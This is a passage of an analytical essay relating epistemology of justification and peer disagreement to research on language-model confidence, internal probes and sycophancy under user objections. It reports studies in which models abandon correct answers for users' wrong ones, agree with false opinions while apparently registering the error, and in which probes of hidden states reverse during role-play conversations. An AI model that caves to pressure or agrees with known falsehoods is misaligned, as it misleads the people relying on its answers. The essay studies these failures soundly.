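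Whether the score leaves the model in Norman's position depends on what else the model has. If the prompt contains only an unexplained "0.2", the model is like Norman with the tingling in Bergmann's example, because it has no indication that the number means anything. If the prompt also explains what the probe measures and how often answers with that score are wrong, the model can reason as BonJour requires: this answer has a certain feature, answers with that feature are usually wrong, so this answer is probably wrong. Norman had no such premises, so the model is no longer in his position.

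The model is in the position of a blindsighted patient who has seen her own test results. Commenting on Smithies's second essay, Jonathan Najenson suggests that once patients learn they are reliable, the unconscious information does become evidence for them. Smithies disagrees. The patient can now reason that she is inclined to guess "X" and that her guesses are usually right, and these two premises justify her conclusion without the unconscious information. Similarly, the text in the prompt justifies the model's doubt, and any other model given the same text would have the same justification. The model has learned something about its hidden state from the score without gaining access to that state.

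A model trained to state the probe's scores, as Xi and colleagues' was, gives better calibrated confidence without having to read anything, but it may have no reason to think its confidence is better calibrated. It resembles the patient with super-blindsight, whose true beliefs simply come to him. Jessie Munton asked Smithies about a patient who also notices a faint feeling before each of these beliefs and finds that the feeling is always right. Smithies replied that the patient could then infer that his belief was probably true, but that the feeling alone would not justify it. If Smithies is right, the trained model is still in Norman's position, even though it is better calibrated than the original. A developer could change that by truthfully telling the model how often it is right when it states a confidence of 66.

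## What the gap means when a user disagrees

When a user objects to an answer, a model can keep the answer, withdraw it or adopt whatever the user suggests. The reasonable choice depends partly on how confident the model should have been before the objection. If its stated confidence differs from what its internal signals indicate, the two may support different choices.

### When to hold firm against an equal

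Philosophers study a human version of this problem in disagreements between epistemic peers, people who considered each other about equally likely to be right before they disagreed. Some philosophers think you can reasonably keep a belief that a peer rejects, and others think you can't. Lackey (2008) rejects both positions in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*. In her view, the force of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence you have in your belief and on what you know about your own situation.

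In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong explains how the two fit together. Suppose a friend disputes the location of a restaurant where you have eaten for 15 years. You know that you haven't been drinking and aren't exhausted, but you can't be as sure that the same is true of your friend. Lackey calls this knowledge about yourself personal information. Because your confidence is so well founded, it is more reasonable to think that something has gone wrong with your friend than with you. You may then stop treating your friend as a peer on this point and keep your belief.

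Besong objects that Lackey's view permits dogmatism. In his main example, Keith sees a man steal a library book and recognises him as Tom Grabit, a student he knows well. He calls out Tom's name and the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence then says that Tom had told him he would be thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith had good reason to be confident, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's, so Lackey's view seems to let him stay as confident as he was. But he should clearly be less sure. An objection can contain evidence, and that evidence matters as well as the reliability of the person objecting.

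Besong also notes that confidence beyond what is justified plausibly gives you no grounds for holding firm. A model therefore can't stand by an answer just because it stated 95% confidence. If stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, citing it as a reason to stand by that answer would also be circular. An internal signal is often a better estimate of whether the answer is correct, but an accessibilist will say that the model isn't entitled to rely on a signal only a probe can find.

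Models also have little information about their own reliability. A person can tell when they are tired, but a model normally gets no warning that a question is of a kind it tends to get wrong unless a developer tells it its track record.

### One objection from different starting points

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time about whether an answer is wrong. They object to 70% of wrong answers and to 30% of right ones. If p is the probability that the answer is right before the objection and r is the user's reliability, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

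p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

For p = 0.95, this is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89. For p = 0.55, it is 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.315), or 0.34. The table also includes the York example from Xi and colleagues and a model whose answers at 95% confidence are right only 60% of the time.

| Starting confidence | Before the objection | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Internal signal | 0.55 | 0.34 |
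| York: stated confidence | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| York: probe | 0.665 | 0.46 |
| Actual success rate of answers at 95% | 0.60 | 0.39 |

After an objection, the answer is still more likely right than wrong only if p is greater than r. If the user is right 70% of the time, the model should keep an answer that it had reason to think was more than 70% likely before the objection, and otherwise stop asserting it. In both pairs, stated confidence is above 70% and the internal signal is below it. York was the wrong answer, so using the probe would have led to the better decision in that case, although one example is weak evidence.

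A model can withdraw its answer without accepting the user's. On a question with many possible answers, York at 0.46 could still be more likely than any other city, and the model should then say that it is unsure. The calculation assumes that the user is equally reliable on every question. It covers only objections that add no information, so it doesn't apply when the user mentions an identical twin.

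Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence, because the user draws on the same knowledge each time. If a model treated each repetition as new evidence, its confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.39 after four repetitions. Similarly, p has to be the model's confidence before the objection. A signal read afterwards may already reflect the objection, so applying the formula to it could count the objection twice.

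### How models weigh disagreement

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this formula. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, told it another model's answer and accuracy, and then let it answer again. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could choose both freely. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx". They measured confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match Gemma's accuracy, rather than asking Gemma to state a number.

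When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice lowered its confidence by, on average, 2.58 times the change given by the formula, compared with about 1.1 times for supporting advice. The table shows the confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to keep or change its answer. Under the formula, this threshold equals the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Threshold from the formula | Gemma's threshold |
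|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

If an answer has a 0.95 probability of being correct and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, that probability should therefore fall only to 0.89. Gemma would have abandoned the answer slightly more than half the time.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. Gemma's confidence rose by about 0.2 even when it received no advice, although its own answer contained no new information. With opposing advice, it changed its answer 39% of the time when it could see its first answer and 85% when it could not. On a task easy enough for it to get every question right, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its own, so it was not just copying the answer it saw.

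In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answer, so both biases operate. They nearly cancelled out in that condition, leaving Gemma's average confidence 0.09 above the ideal after opposing advice. But an average close to the ideal doesn't mean the model holds firm when it should. Gemma held firm partly because it had already given the answer, which is not evidence that the answer is correct.

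The formula also requires the model to account for how reliable the user is. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this in seven small open models. When a user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Each model's rate varied by at most 4.4 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

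Larger models do better when the prompt gives a source's track record. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four commercial models and found that they followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer barely changed how often they adopted a user's false belief. This suggests that they give the user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than merely trying to please the user.

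A model that rarely gives in to users may still judge objections poorly. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the prompt described the source as trustworthy, Opus still adopted only 27% of suggestions, compared with 98% for Sonnet. In half of these tests, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. A model that could perfectly tell good suggestions from bad would therefore have adopted half of them, so Opus must have rejected many useful corrections.

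### Whether the internal signal survives

Tran tracked four confidence signals through the same conversations. He asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and trained a probe on the hidden states of its first answers. He then kept the probe fixed while a simulated user asked again, agreed, or said the answer was wrong and proposed another.

The probe's score tended to follow whichever answer the model kept. It fell when the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one and rose when the model switched to the right answer, as a good correctness signal should. But it also rose when the model merely repeated a wrong answer, even though nothing had made that answer more likely to be right. This rise averaged 0.32 after the user asked the model to answer again, on questions the probe had not seen in training.

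The next table gives each signal's AUROC before and after the user argued for a wrong answer:

| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Before the user disagreed, the probe was far better than stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but afterward it was worse. Stated confidence had become more informative, though it was still badly calibrated, averaging 0.10 when 44% of the answers were right. P(True) fell by about 0.26 on average but still ranked answers as well as before. When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.845, so the model gave "True" an average probability of at most 0.155 for the answer it had just adopted. In most of these cases, the model would have rejected the new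 answer if asked whether it was true.

These results come from one model and one set of questions. The probe's rise on repeated wrong answers also appeared in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up on new questions in four other models. Tran had predicted that, after misleading persuasion, the fixed probe would identify right answers better than stated confidence would, but his pilot experiment did not clearly support this.

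Longer conversations can reverse an internal signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Some of the training prompts included instructions to give the opposite of the real answer, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting what the model was about to say. The researchers then replayed a conversation in which an assistant makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Its scores for basic science stayed roughly the same, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the probe was still working.

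Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. When they had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores flipped back and forth with the role. Science fiction stories, which the prompt clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. Disputing one trivia answer is far milder pressure, so these experiments show only that such a signal can reverse.

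Researchers have also looked inside small models for the right answer after a user states a wrong one. Wang and colleagues converted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B into answer scores at each layer. Without an opinion in the prompt, the right answer pulled ahead in the later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same model, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt at about layer 12, before the model began retrieving an answer at layer 17. The components that normally retrieve the right answer then retrieved the user's answer instead.

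Pandey (2026) studied twelve open models with up to 72 billion weights in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The components that respond most strongly to false statements presented alone largely overlap with those that respond when a user's opinion is false. Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway. Both findings can be true if some components detect that the user's claim is false but the position that produces the answer never favours the right answer. However, Pandey's probes carried over only moderately well between the two situations, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85, and all the tests were single exchanges.

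When the user asked only "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that different components were involved. Several of these still encoded the original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it. But that answer was visible in the conversation, and the researchers had chosen cases where it was correct. The components may therefore have encoded only what the model had said, and not whether it was true.

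Other evidence shows that models can give in without losing the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), two models that had immediately accepted a user's false assumption still chose the true statement over 95% of the time in a separate test. That test shows what they could say in a fresh context, but not what their hidden states indicated during the dispute. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined disputes in which a model's reasoning stayed correct but its final answer yielded to the user. In 84% of these cases, the right option was still the most probable next token just after the reasoning. By contrast, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used hidden states during the reasoning to predict how strongly a model was leaning towards the user's wrong answer, so at least some of the internal activity shifts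 before the reasoning ends.

A developer who wants to use a probe in a dispute should save its score from before the user's objection, since a later score may have risen only because the model repeated itself. Another option, from *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), is to train a probe on whole conversations so that it can learn to correct for persuasion.

### Good grounds and reasons to offer

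A model's firmness is well grounded if the model tends to keep right answers, give up wrong ones, and change its answer more readily when the objection is better. Researchers can measure this without determining whether the model understands why it holds firm.

Qwen2.5-7B first got 119 of Tran's 200 questions right. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, it replaced 71 of those right answers with wrong ones and corrected 12 of its 81 errors. Tran also showed four models a sentence from a reference document that didn't contain the answer, and they kept only 30% to 78% of their right answers.

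The wording of an objection can even reverse whether a model gives up right or wrong answers more often. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), one model gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opinion, by 16.5 percentage points. When the user expressed only doubt, it gave up wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points. Its firmness was therefore a useful sign of correctness when the user expressed doubt, but misleading when the user stated an opinion.

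When a user disagrees, a model might support its answer with evidence about the subject, such as a document that names Glasgow as the 1990 City of Culture. It might also cite evidence about itself, such as a record of being right 90% of the time on similar questions. A probe's score gives the model neither kind of evidence unless someone puts the score in the prompt and explains it.

A developer could program a system to keep an answer whenever the probe's first score was higher than the user's known reliability. If the probe were accurate, the system's firmness would be well grounded and would fully satisfy a reliabilist, even though the model might have no information about why the answer was kept. Conversely, a model can produce a sound argument for an answer it would have kept without that argument, just because the answer already appeared in the conversation as its own.

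A reason is also more useful to the user than a repeated confidence figure. If the model repeats that it is 95% sure, the user can rely on that figure only as far as the model's record at that confidence level supports it. The user can check a reason, and it could change their mind, just as learning about a twin should change Keith's. Suppose the model rechecks its answer and finds no such reason, and it has access to a record showing that only 60% of its answers at 95% confidence are right. If a user who is right 70% of the time objects, the model should stop insisting on its answer, whatever a probe might find.
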